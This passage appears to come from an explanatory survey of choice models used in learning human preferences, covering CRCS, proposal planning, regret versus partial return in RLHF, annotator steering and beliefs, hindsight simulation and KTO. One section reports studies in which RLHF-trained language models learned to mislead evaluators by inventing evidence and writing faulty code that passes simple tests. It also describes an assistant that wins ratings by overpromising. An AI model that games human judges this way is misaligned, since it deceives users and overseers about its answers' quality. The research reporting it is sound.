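The researchers tested the new models on the same four datasets as the older ones. In these datasets, people chose among three hotels described by price and rating, between two voting districts, among six hypothetical alternative-fuel cars with 21 features, and among three rental properties. Each person choosing rental properties had made hundreds of choices, so the researchers fitted a separate model to each participant in that dataset. In all the models, utility was a weighted sum of the features.

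The average loss on held-out choices shows modest differences. Lower is better, and the first row gives the loss from guessing at random:

| Model | Hotels | Districts | Cars | Rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.099 | 0.693 | 1.792 | 1.099 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.944 | 0.638 | 1.593 | 0.629 |
| Linear context logit | 0.910 | 0.614 | 1.563 | 0.613 |
| CRCS | 0.882 | 0.627 | 1.573 | 0.612 |
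| LC-CRCS | 0.882 | 0.610 | 1.591 | 0.605 |

On hotels, the gain over Bradley–Terry amounts to raising the typical probability given to the chosen hotel from 39% to 41%. LC-CRCS did significantly better than the earlier models on hotels, districts and rentals. CRCS alone did worse than the linear context logit on districts, so some of the combined model's success there came from the older method.

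The linear context logit predicted the car choices best, though its lead over CRCS was not statistically significant. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that CRCS had too little training data. They could generate new sets of hotels, districts and properties, but not of cars, because the cars' features depended on the participant (price, for instance, was relative to income). They therefore had to train CRCS on the limited number of choice sets in the original study. This explanation is reasonable, but it shows a practical weakness of the method, which needs a good description of the options people might encounter as well as their choices. LC-CRCS also did worse than CRCS on cars, although the two models are identical when LC-CRCS's extra parameters are zero. The probable reason is that LC-CRCS overfitted the training choices or that the fitting produced poor parameter values.

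CRCS had a larger advantage when the researchers compared the inferred utilities with small groups' rankings of six sets of voting districts by compactness. Agreement with these rankings was 0.62 for CRCS, 0.53 for LC-CRCS and 0.29 for the linear context logit, even though CRCS predicted choices between pairs of districts less well than the linear context logit did.

That result depended on restricting the models' other parameters. Without restrictions, CRCS scored −0.17 and the linear context logit −0.36, both worse than Bradley–Terry. De Peuter and colleagues think this is because participants had different ideas of compactness, and the more flexible models fitted their disagreement as context effects. To make disagreement count as noise in CRCS, the researchers required comparisons to be almost error-free and value estimates to be very noisy. They tuned the restrictions on one of the six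 rankings and then evaluated the models on all six. CRCS may well recover preferences better, but this test needs repeating on rankings not used for tuning.

They also tested how quickly the models learned about an individual. For each of 75 people in the rental study, an algorithm repeatedly selected the question expected to be most informative and looked up the recorded answer. Over 25 questions, both versions of CRCS predicted the person's remaining choices better than the other models. CRCS has common context effects built in, whereas the linear context logit must learn them from the answers. This could help an assistant that can ask each person only a few questions.

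#### Three simulated applications

De Peuter and colleagues also simulated three tasks in which an assistant learns a designer's preferences and recommends designs. The first involved the front structure of a car, where the thickness of five metal parts affected three objectives. The second involved a water drainage network with six objectives. In both, the assistant repeatedly asked a simulated designer to choose among three options. Most of the improvement in its recommendations came within about ten questions.

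In the third task, the assistant learned a simulated chemist's preferences among ways to make a molecule, based on factors such as the cost of ingredients and the chance that the reactions would succeed. The researchers added these preferences to AiZynthFinder, a program that searches for sequences of chemical reactions. With them, the program recommended sequences that suited the simulated chemists better than those from the standard version, which uses one fixed scoring rule for everyone.

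In all three tasks, the simulated people chose according to CRCS, the same model that the assistant used to interpret their choices. The results show that the assistant can recover preferences when its model of the person is correct, but not how well it would work with engineers or chemists who choose differently.

### Proposals that users can't easily check

A user may reject a good proposal because checking it takes too much effort. For example, a programmer may turn down a forty-file rewrite that would improve the software, but accept a small patch. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, studied how an assistant should allow for this when it suggests edits, plans or designs.

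They start from a form of bounded rationality in which people have a low-effort default $q$ and depart from it only as far as the benefit justifies. The person's choice probabilities $p$ maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\kappa} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with $1/\kappa$ in place of the penalty λ and the default in place of the original language model. The solution is $p(a) \propto q(a)\,e^{\kappa U(a)}$. If the default gives every option the same probability, this is the Boltzmann rule with β = κ, so behaviour that looks like random error can also be optimal for someone who trades utility against effort in this particular way.

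Zhu and colleagues assume that the default leans further towards rejection as a proposal moves away from the user's current work. The probability of acceptance is then

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\left(\kappa\left[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal is than the current work, $d$ is its distance from that work, $g(d)$ converts distance into difficulty, and $\rho$ is how strongly difficulty deters this user. $\kappa$ sets how decisively the user responds to the balance between gain and difficulty.

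To plan well, the assistant needs to learn $\rho$ from the user's responses. Zhu and colleagues measure what one response reveals about it by the Fisher information, $\kappa^2 g(d)^2 P(1 - P)$, where $P$ is the probability of acceptance. In their example, $\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$, $g(d) = d^2$ and $\Delta V = d$, so more distant proposals are better but the cost of checking them grows faster than the benefit:

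| Distance | Gain | Cost of checking | Accepted | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The most informative proposal is near distance 3, where users accept only about 18% of proposals, rather than at distance 2, where acceptance and rejection are equally likely. A nearby proposal is so easy to check that $\rho$ hardly affects the response. A very distant one is almost certain to be rejected, so the assistant learns little when it is. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative distance always lies where rejection is more likely than acceptance, provided that difficulty keeps growing with distance and eventually far outpaces the gain.

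The calculation treats the user's preferences as known. In practice, a rejection may mean that the proposal was hard to check or that the user didn't want it. The planner therefore tracks the user's preferences together with $\rho$ and $\kappa$. Before each proposal, it accounts for the user's possible responses, the information each would provide and the proposals that could follow.

All the tests use simulated users who follow the formula above. In one test, the assistant had five proposals to guide a user from a shared path to the end of one of four branches. It did not know which branch the user preferred. When checking took more effort, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that learned the same things about the user but considered only the next step. An assistant that knew the user's parameters from the start succeeded in 99%. When checking took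 less effort, the planner did no better than the simpler methods.

A second test isolated the value of learning from a response. The assistant could make two proposals and use the first to find out which of two goals the user preferred. The planner did so every time and succeeded in 81.5% of runs. A version that also looked two steps ahead, but ignored what it would learn from the first response, succeeded in 55.5%.

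Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure of difficulty probably depends on the task. In software, a one-line change may be hard to check if many other parts of the program rely on it. Their formula also assumes that difficulty makes people reject proposals. A tired programmer might instead approve a long change without reading it, in which case difficulty would make approval more likely.

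### Flexible limits and free text

Critics can fairly object that a researcher who is free to choose any limits can make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, the attraction and compromise effects shrink when people have less time, and Howes and colleagues reproduce this by assuming that haste makes comparisons less reliable. If they had assumed that haste mainly harms the value estimates, their model would have predicted larger effects. The menu study has a similar problem, because its researchers added memory and other abilities after seeing where the simpler model failed, and a model with more parameters usually fits better.

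The objection is weaker when researchers constrain the limits with evidence other than the choices themselves. They can measure how long people look at a menu item or test how accurately they compare prices, then keep those values fixed when predicting new behaviour. They can also test the model on held-out choices, a test CRCS passed on most of its datasets. But good predictions don't show that people have the assumed limits, since the linear context logit predicts almost as well without describing any mental process.

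Howes and colleagues do not claim that people carry out the Bayesian calculation. A simpler habit, such as favouring options that win more comparisons, could achieve much of the benefit and produce the same reversals. This makes the theory more believable as psychology, but researchers can't tell from choices alone which process people use.

These models of choice also need a list of attributes for each option, which makes them harder to apply to language models. Hotels have prices and ratings, but a chatbot's answers have no ready-made attributes. De Peuter and colleagues say that CRCS could be applied directly to answers once someone had described them by features. Another language model might score each answer for accuracy, clarity and tone, but an annotator may notice different things or miss an error that is reflected in the scores. CRCS also works only with choice sets of a fixed size,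 so a network trained on sets of three options can't be used for a choice between two.

Like De Peuter and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues do not train a reward model for a language model. When they compare their method with earlier ones, they list RLHF as modelling neither the user's mental limits nor the cost of evaluating a proposal.

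## What people judge when they compare behaviours or answers

A choice rule turns differences in value into probabilities, but it doesn't specify what gives an option its value. For a hotel, a weighted sum of price and rating may be enough. Behaviour over time is harder to score. Someone comparing two short clips of a car might prefer the one that covered more ground, the one that ended in a safer place, or the one with better driving. A learning algorithm that assumes the wrong criterion can infer the wrong preferences from the choice.

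Most RLHF research assumes that people judge a clip by the reward collected during it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued that people also consider what the system could have done instead and the situation it is in when the clip ends.

### Partial return and regret

RL researchers call a short stretch of behaviour a segment. At each step $t$, the system is in some state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The partial return of a segment with $n$ steps is the sum of its rewards:

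$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

Regret measures how far the segment falls short of the best available behaviour. It requires a further quantity, $V^*(s)$, which is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from state $s$ onwards. If every action has a certain result,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(G + V^*(s_n)\right)$$

The first term is what the system could have earned from the start. The bracket contains what it did earn plus what it can still earn. A segment without mistakes has a regret of zero.

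In the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of preferring segment A to segment B are $G_A - G_B$ if people judge by partial return, and $\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A$ if they judge by regret.

Suppose a robot is five steps from an exit and loses one point per step, so the best it can do from the start is −5. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the exit, and the other shows it taking two steps away:

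| Segment | Partial return | Best reward still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the exit | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the exit | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Partial return predicts that people will be evenly split between the segments. Regret predicts that 98% will prefer the first.

When results depend on chance, Knox and colleagues define the regret of each action as $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average total reward from taking action $a$ and then behaving as well as possible. The optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)$, is the negative of this regret, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

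This definition removes luck from the judgement. If a $2 lottery ticket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1,000, buying it loses a dollar on average. Someone who buys it and wins is $998 better off, so partial return ranks buying the ticket above keeping the money, while regret ranks it below whether or not the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training or how the question is asked.

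Comparisons can also reveal more about the task if people judge by regret rather than partial return. If we add two points to every step of the robot's task, each step earns a point and the robot does best by never leaving. The partial return of both segments rises by four, so the predicted choice stays the same. If people judge by partial return, comparisons of equally long segments therefore can't show whether the robot should leave quickly or stay forever. Comparisons based on regret can, because regret depends on the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best behaviour, while those based on partial return sometimes do not. However, their regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which may be hard for a non-expert.

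### The delivery game

To find out which quantity people use, Knox and colleagues taught participants a simple game. A van crosses a grid of streets, earning $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs one or two dollars depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks change the cost by a dollar. Participants drove the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. As in Ghosal and colleagues' work on the rationality parameter, the researchers assigned the goal to study how people judged progress towards it.

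After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore predicted choices better, but only slightly, raising the typical probability given to a participant's answer from roughly 54% to 57%. Both models left much of people's behaviour unexplained. In a separate analysis that held the difference in partial return constant, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more, which also supports the regret model.

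The researchers also used the choices to learn the game's rewards. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. But the researchers had collected extra comparisons, including segments that ended early, to compensate for partial return's weakness. Without the extra comparisons, partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

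### What a reward model's scores mean

If people judge by regret, most developers have misread what their reward models learn. The standard method assigns each action a number so that the sums over two segments predict which one people prefer. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that these numbers are optimal advantages if people judge by regret. The developer then gives them to an RL algorithm as rewards.

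With exact advantages, this mistake does little harm. The best action in every state scores zero and all others score less, so a system that maximises the total still behaves optimally. However, the scores already account for later consequences, so the RL step is unnecessary and the system could take the highest-scoring action each time.

Learned scores contain errors, which can matter when a task has no fixed length. If a system can earn a positive total by going round a loop, it will repeat the loop forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, it will try to finish, even where continuing would be better. Treating the scores as rewards and using them as advantages led to different performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, this bias towards finishing or continuing correctly predicted which method did better.

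Knox and colleagues applied the argument to language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. In a conversation, each answer is an action and the user's reply leads to the next state. Developers usually train the model to maximise the score of each answer separately, as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards are supposed to add up over the whole conversation, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage. For example, when an annotator prefers a reply that asks about a patient's other medicines, the preference may already reflect the better advice the question makes possible.

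The training code is the same under both interpretations, but what developers can safely do next depends on which one is correct. A developer who wants a model to plan over a long conversation might add up the scores of its answers. A Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, so the model gains by prolonging the conversation if typical answers score +2, or by ending it if they score −2. The paper reports no experiments with language models, and annotators may not think about later turns. When a single answer ends the exchange, regret and partial return predict the same choices, so the distinction disappears.

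### Changing how people choose

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's choices fit a preference model, whereas researchers usually try to make the model fit the choices. In each of three studies with the delivery game, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and used a third as a control.

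In the first study, participants saw each segment's partial return or regret while choosing. The researchers didn't tell them to use the numbers. This was a test of principle, since a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward and wouldn't need annotators.

In the second study, participants learned to work out either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", practised on examples with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs without help. The question also named the quantity they had learned.

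The third study changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how many choices each quantity predicted correctly, assuming people always choose the segment that is better by that measure. It also includes a follow-up to the training study, in which participants learned the rule in the delivery game and then applied it in a new spaceship game.

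| Study | People per group | Partial return: control | Partial return: steered | Regret: control | Regret: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | 39–43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had the largest effect overall, and training also worked within the same game. The new question moved choices towards partial return but had no clear effect for regret. In every control group, regret predicted choices better than partial return, which agrees with the 2022 study.

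Training in partial return carried over to the spaceship game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that participants were tired, because calculating regret requires working out the best possible future as well as adding up the past. On seven-point scales, the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating (2.4 against 1.2) and less skill at calculating the quantity they were trained in (4.6 against 6.0). The researchers also note that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. This explanation is weaker, because the control group's 73% was well below the 86% that the partial-return group reached with its own rule.

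Another follow-up added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so the researchers could test a third quantity, the change in expected return. This counts the reward collected and the change in expected future reward, but still includes the effects of luck. They tried to steer one group towards it by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question had no significant effect on how well that quantity predicted choices, but it made choices fit regret significantly better. A plausible wording can therefore shift people towards a rule the researchers didn't intend.

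These results are less certain than the percentages make them seem, because the groups were small. The significance tests treated choices as separate observations, although each person in the later studies made about 50 of them. The researchers also replaced participants who failed the comprehension or attention checks. In the training study, they removed nine people each from the control and partial-return groups but only one from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

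Closer agreement with a rule also doesn't guarantee a better reward model. Participants trained in partial return followed it well, but their choices often led to poor driving. The random segments included too few that ended early, so the data had the weakness described above. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of the missing kind improved the results. In the spaceship game, the regret group's choices fitted regret no better than the control group's but led to better driving, so something other than closer agreement with the rule must have helped.

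#### Whether it is legitimate to fit people to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express a goal, not the goal itself. They could check this because they had assigned the goal. A developer who trains annotators to judge chatbot answers has no such check, and may not notice if the training also changes what the annotators consider a good answer.

Annotators' judgements can be influenced even when nobody tries to guide them. The researchers cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements when they believed their answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it a norm. Developers already give annotators written instructions, and asking a precise question could make the answers easier to interpret, as a good survey question does.

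The stronger objection is that a rule can exclude things annotators care about. If they must judge only immediate outcomes, they can't object that a pleasant answer will cause trouble next week. After the training study, the partial-return group rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret group, so many were apparently giving answers they only partly accepted. Training people to apply a rule seems legitimate when they know what they are being asked and the developer treats their answers as evidence about that question alone, but much less so when the developer presents those answers as their overall preferences.

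Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people more than one question. Answers based on partial return can show that winning the lottery is better than losing, while answers based on regret can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A system would learn more from both kinds of answer than from either alone.

### What annotators believe a system can do

Regret compares each action with the best possible future, but a trained system may not be able to achieve that future. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If annotators prefer it because they assume perfect driving, they may teach an imperfect car to take the cliff road, where it could drive off the edge.

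Their model replaces the best possible behaviour with the behaviour that the annotator expects from the system after training, $\pi_{\text{belief}}$. With noise set to the usual level, the log-odds of preferring segment A to B are

$$\sum_{A} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{B} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)$$

The advantage $A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}$ measures how much better an action is than the system's expected behaviour, assuming that the system then acts as the annotator expects. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps less weight.

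Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 points if the car stays on it and −10 if it falls, while the inland road is worth 0. An annotator who expects a 10% chance of falling values the cliff road at 8 points and recommends it. If the real chance is 60%, the cliff road is worth −2 points and the annotator has recommended the wrong road. An annotator who underestimates the car can make the opposite error, recommending the inland road when the car could handle the cliff road.

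Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads annotators to give the preferences that train the best system. If the system can learn any behaviour and receives unlimited error-free preferences, annotators should assume it is perfect. Otherwise, they may do better to assume it is less capable. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that misjudging an action's value by $\delta$ makes the trained system lose at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The guarantee is loose because an error of one point allows a loss of up to 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. In practice, an error matters less in situations the system rarely reaches.

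They also simulated a system crossing a small grid with two cliffs. It made a random move some of the time, and simulated annotators either assumed that it never did or knew the true rate. The table gives the average total reward after training:

| Rate of random moves | Annotators assume none | Annotators know the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
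| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

When the system was very unreliable, annotators with accurate beliefs about its reliability helped it learn to avoid the cliffs. At a 10% rate, annotators who wrongly assumed it was perfect produced the better result. The simulation suggests that assuming perfection is sometimes harmful, but not that more accurate beliefs generally produce better systems.

#### The driving study

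To test whether such beliefs affect real choices, Dandekar and colleagues showed people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car overtake safely and obey the law. Another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Of the 259 people who took part, the final analysis included 46 per group.

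People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small by the researchers' measure. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would prefer more cautious driving roughly two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video.

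The researchers also asked the first two groups which skills the car needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the written replies for safety concerns. The replies were more negative after the crash video. This suggests beliefs about the car had changed, though the video may also have reminded people that driving is dangerous. The analysis used only choices that participants made with extreme confidence, and the videos may also have affected that confidence. The researchers did not train a car on the resulting preferences, so the study can't show that correcting beliefs improves a system.

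Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators examples of the current system's behaviour and updating the examples as training continues. They consider this manipulation if the examples are unrepresentative. A developer who hides failures to obtain bolder choices, for example, is misleading the annotators. For language models, the advice seems most relevant to systems that carry out long tasks. Unlike someone comparing two finished poems, an annotator comparing two plans for rewriting a company's database needs some idea of whether the model can complete them.

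### Answers that are hard to check

To judge by any of these quantities, people need to know what the system has done, and with a chatbot's answer they often don't. A wrong dose or a faulty line of code may look as good as a correct one, and annotators then have to rely on cues such as tone.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested the effect of tone by having language models write more and less assertive answers. People noticed fewer of the factual errors in assertive answers, so these answers seemed more accurate than they were. Factual accuracy also had too little influence on overall preference ratings. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback increases assertiveness disproportionately, as we would expect if annotators reward it.

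Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), examined what happens when training exploits this weakness. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but not more accurate. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programming problems. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

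The models learned to mislead without being instructed to, because training rewarded approval and a persuasive error can earn as much approval as a correct answer. Collecting more judgements won't remove this bias, because it is systematic. The models were small by today's standards and the time limits were tight, so the percentages don't show how often current systems mislead people. Developers increasingly use verifiable rewards, which help with such errors in code and mathematics, but advice about which product to buy or which course to take is harder to check automatically.

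### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy in *RLHS: Mitigating Misalignment in RLHF with Hindsight Simulation* (2025). They argue that people who rate advice immediately are rating their prediction of how it will turn out. The chatbot supplies much of the information behind that prediction, so it can get a higher rating by making the user too optimistic.

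Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with a particular feature, and the assistant doesn't know whether the one in stock has it. If the assistant says it does, the customer is pleased and gives a high rating. If the television turns out to lack the feature, the customer is disappointed only after buying it, when the rating is already in the training data.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rating. The customer talks with the assistant and decides what to do. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding that the television they bought lacks a feature they wanted. After seeing this outcome, the customer rates the conversation or chooses between two conversations. The rest of the training can use the same algorithms as ordinary RLHF.

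Simulated customers provided the training feedback. Models trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers but served them worse, while those trained on hindsight ratings served them better. In a test with human participants, people who used the hindsight-trained assistant were more likely to get what they wanted, and were more satisfied, than those who used the assistant trained by ordinary RLHF. The human test is better evidence than the simulations alone, though a shopping task with a clear requirement suits the method well. Later experiments added restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

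The method depends on how well the simulator predicts consequences. The researchers argue that hindsight can help even if the simulated outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world, because the rating no longer depends directly on the expectations the assistant gave the user. That may discourage an assistant from hiding a problem it can predict. Simulation can't reveal a problem that neither the assistant nor the simulator can predict, such as a drug interaction missing from both models' training data. If the simulator systematically predicts good outcomes for bad advice, it would also train the assistant to give more of that advice.

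Hindsight also brings back the lottery problem. If the simulator happens to draw the winning number, a customer may praise the advice to buy a ticket. Likewise, people may rate sound medical advice poorly because the simulated patient was unlucky. Showing people several possible outcomes, in proportion to their likelihood, would reduce this error but require more simulation and more of each person's time.

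## Reference points and loss aversion in language-model training

The customer who bought the wrong television was disappointed partly because the assistant had promised more. Someone who expected less might have been happy with the same set. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes this way, as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a popular method for training language models, uses a version of their formula. KTO trains models well, but that may not be because annotators judge answers as the theory describes.

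### Prospect theory

People usually take what they have now, or what they expect, as the reference point. The theory makes three further claims. The first is diminishing sensitivity, which means that gains and losses matter less the further they are from the reference point. For example, winning $100 instead of nothing feels like a bigger improvement than winning $1,100 instead of $1,000. The second is loss aversion, which means that losses matter more than gains of the same size. The third is that people give small probabilities too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little.

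Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured these effects by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and certain sums of money. With the median estimates, the value of gaining or losing $x$ dollars is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent produces diminishing sensitivity, and 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient. In a gamble with at most one gain and one loss, a probability $p$ receives the weight

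$$\omega(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as about 91%.

Suppose a coin toss wins $150 or loses $100, an average gain of $25. The win has a value of 82.2 and the loss a value of −129.5. The even chance counts as 0.421 for the win and 0.454 for the loss, so the gamble is worth

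$$0.421 \times 82.2 - 0.454 \times 129.5 \approx -24$$

The theory predicts that people will refuse it. By this formula, they would accept only if the win were at least $274. The students' median answer was $202, so the formula overstates their caution here, but they still wanted to win about twice what they might lose.

Another pair of problems shows why the theory needs a reference point. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger sum. To accept the risk of losing $30 more, they wanted to win $62 more. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every outcome, so that neither gamble could lose money, the students wanted only $29 more.

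### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turns prospect theory into a training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. The method learns from individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable, for example by a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons between answers.

KTO has no separate reward model. It calculates an implied reward from how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

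$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

As before, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step. An answer's implied reward is the log-ratio $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so an answer that has become twice as likely has an implied reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The log-ratio works as a reward because, at the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, it equals the reward divided by the penalty $\lambda$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

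The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old models, which is the average implied reward of the answers that the new model would give. The value of an answer is then

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} w_D\,\sigma\left(c\,[r(x,y) - z_0]\right) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ w_U\,\sigma\left(c\,[z_0 - r(x,y)]\right) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

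Here σ is the logistic function, $c$ sets how quickly the curve flattens, and $w_D$ and $w_U$ weight the two kinds of answer. (Ethayarajh and colleagues write these as β, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$.) Training minimises each answer's weight minus its value. The researchers replaced Tversky and Kahneman's power function because its exponent made training numerically unstable. Like the power function, the logistic curve is steepest near the reference point and flatter further away.

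Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require generating many new answers. The researchers instead pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. They use the result as the reference point for the whole batch.

#### One update

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The old model gave each a probability of 50%, and the model in training now gives A 60%. A user gives A a thumbs-up. With $c$ and both weights set to 1, the update works as follows:

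1. A's implied reward is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182, and B's is log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223.
2. The reference point is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020, so A is 0.162 above it.
3. A's value is σ(0.162) = 0.540, and the loss is 1 − 0.540 = 0.460.
4. The loss falls at a rate of 0.540 × 0.460 = 0.248 as A's implied reward rises. That reward rises at a rate of 0.4, B's probability, as the log-odds of A over B rise. The gradient for the log-odds is therefore 0.248 × 0.4 = 0.099 in size.
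5. With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise from 0.405 to 0.505, and A's probability rises from 60% to 62.4%.

A thumbs-down would have lowered A to 57.6%. If undesirable answers had 2.25 times the weight, to match Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion coefficient, the same thumbs-down would have lowered A to 54.5%.

Answers far from the reference point have little effect on training. At the default setting of $c = 0.1$, an answer 20 points above or below the reference point affects the model 42% as strongly as one at the reference point, and an answer 60 points away affects it only 1% as strongly.

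### The value function in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, by using the implied rewards of the two answers as scores in the Bradley–Terry loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that DPO already contains a value function like the one in prospect theory. The rejected answer is the reference point, and the value of the chosen answer is $\log \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is λ times its lead in implied reward. Raising $d$ from 0 to 2 adds 0.57 to the value, while lowering it from 0 to −2 subtracts 1.43, about 2.5 times as much.

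We can infer little about annotators from this resemblance, because the curve is the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, which follows from Luce's axiom or from random error without any loss aversion. The curve also differs in shape from Tversky and Kahneman's, which changes slope abruptly at the reference point. In DPO, a fall of one point counts only 1.6 times as much as an equal rise, and very small rises and falls count almost equally. Sensitivity to losses also grows with distance from the reference point in DPO, whereas it diminishes in theirs.

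Ethayarajh and colleagues call DPO, KTO and similar methods "human-aware losses". Their definition requires a reference point and a value function that never decreases, but not loss aversion, so a linear value function would qualify. They explain the name as an analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, not a claim that a simple formula captures human behaviour. However, they also conclude that these methods work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making.

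### What the 2024 experiments found

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on the same data by splitting each pair of answers into a desirable and an undesirable one. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion on three public datasets. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with answers from the data. When they first trained the models on example answers, KTO and DPO did about equally well. Without that step, KTO did significantly better on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

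Human judges found a clearer advantage for KTO. They compared the dataset's answers with those from two versions of Mistral, one trained with KTO and the other with DPO, on 214 prompts for each version. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

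KTO also worked when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on unpaired answers. A Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed one trained with DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples from the KTO model's data and gave the remaining desirable ones more weight. A Mistral model trained with KTO on only one answer per prompt outperformed one trained with DPO, using 72% less data.

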